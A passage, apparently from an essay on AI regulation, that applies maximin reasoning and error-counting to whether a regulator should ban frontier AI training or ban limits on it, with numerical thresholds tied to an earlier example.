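Maximin's recommendation on AI can also depend on which disasters a regulator lists. A regulator who lists only the disasters that AI might cause will want to ban frontier training, while one who lists only those it might prevent, such as a pandemic that a better model could have helped to stop, will want to ban the limits. If a regulator lists both kinds, maximin may produce a tie.

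Counting errors avoids the tie, because the harm of a false positive can include the chance that the restricted model would have prevented a disaster. Suppose that chance is 1 in 1,000 for each safe model, and that the disaster would be as bad as a miss. A miss is then at most 1,000 times as bad as a false positive. If the chance were above 1 in 196, the blunt limit in the thousand-model example could never be better than the detailed rule. Making both disasters worse wouldn't change either result, because it would increase the harm of both errors by the same proportion.
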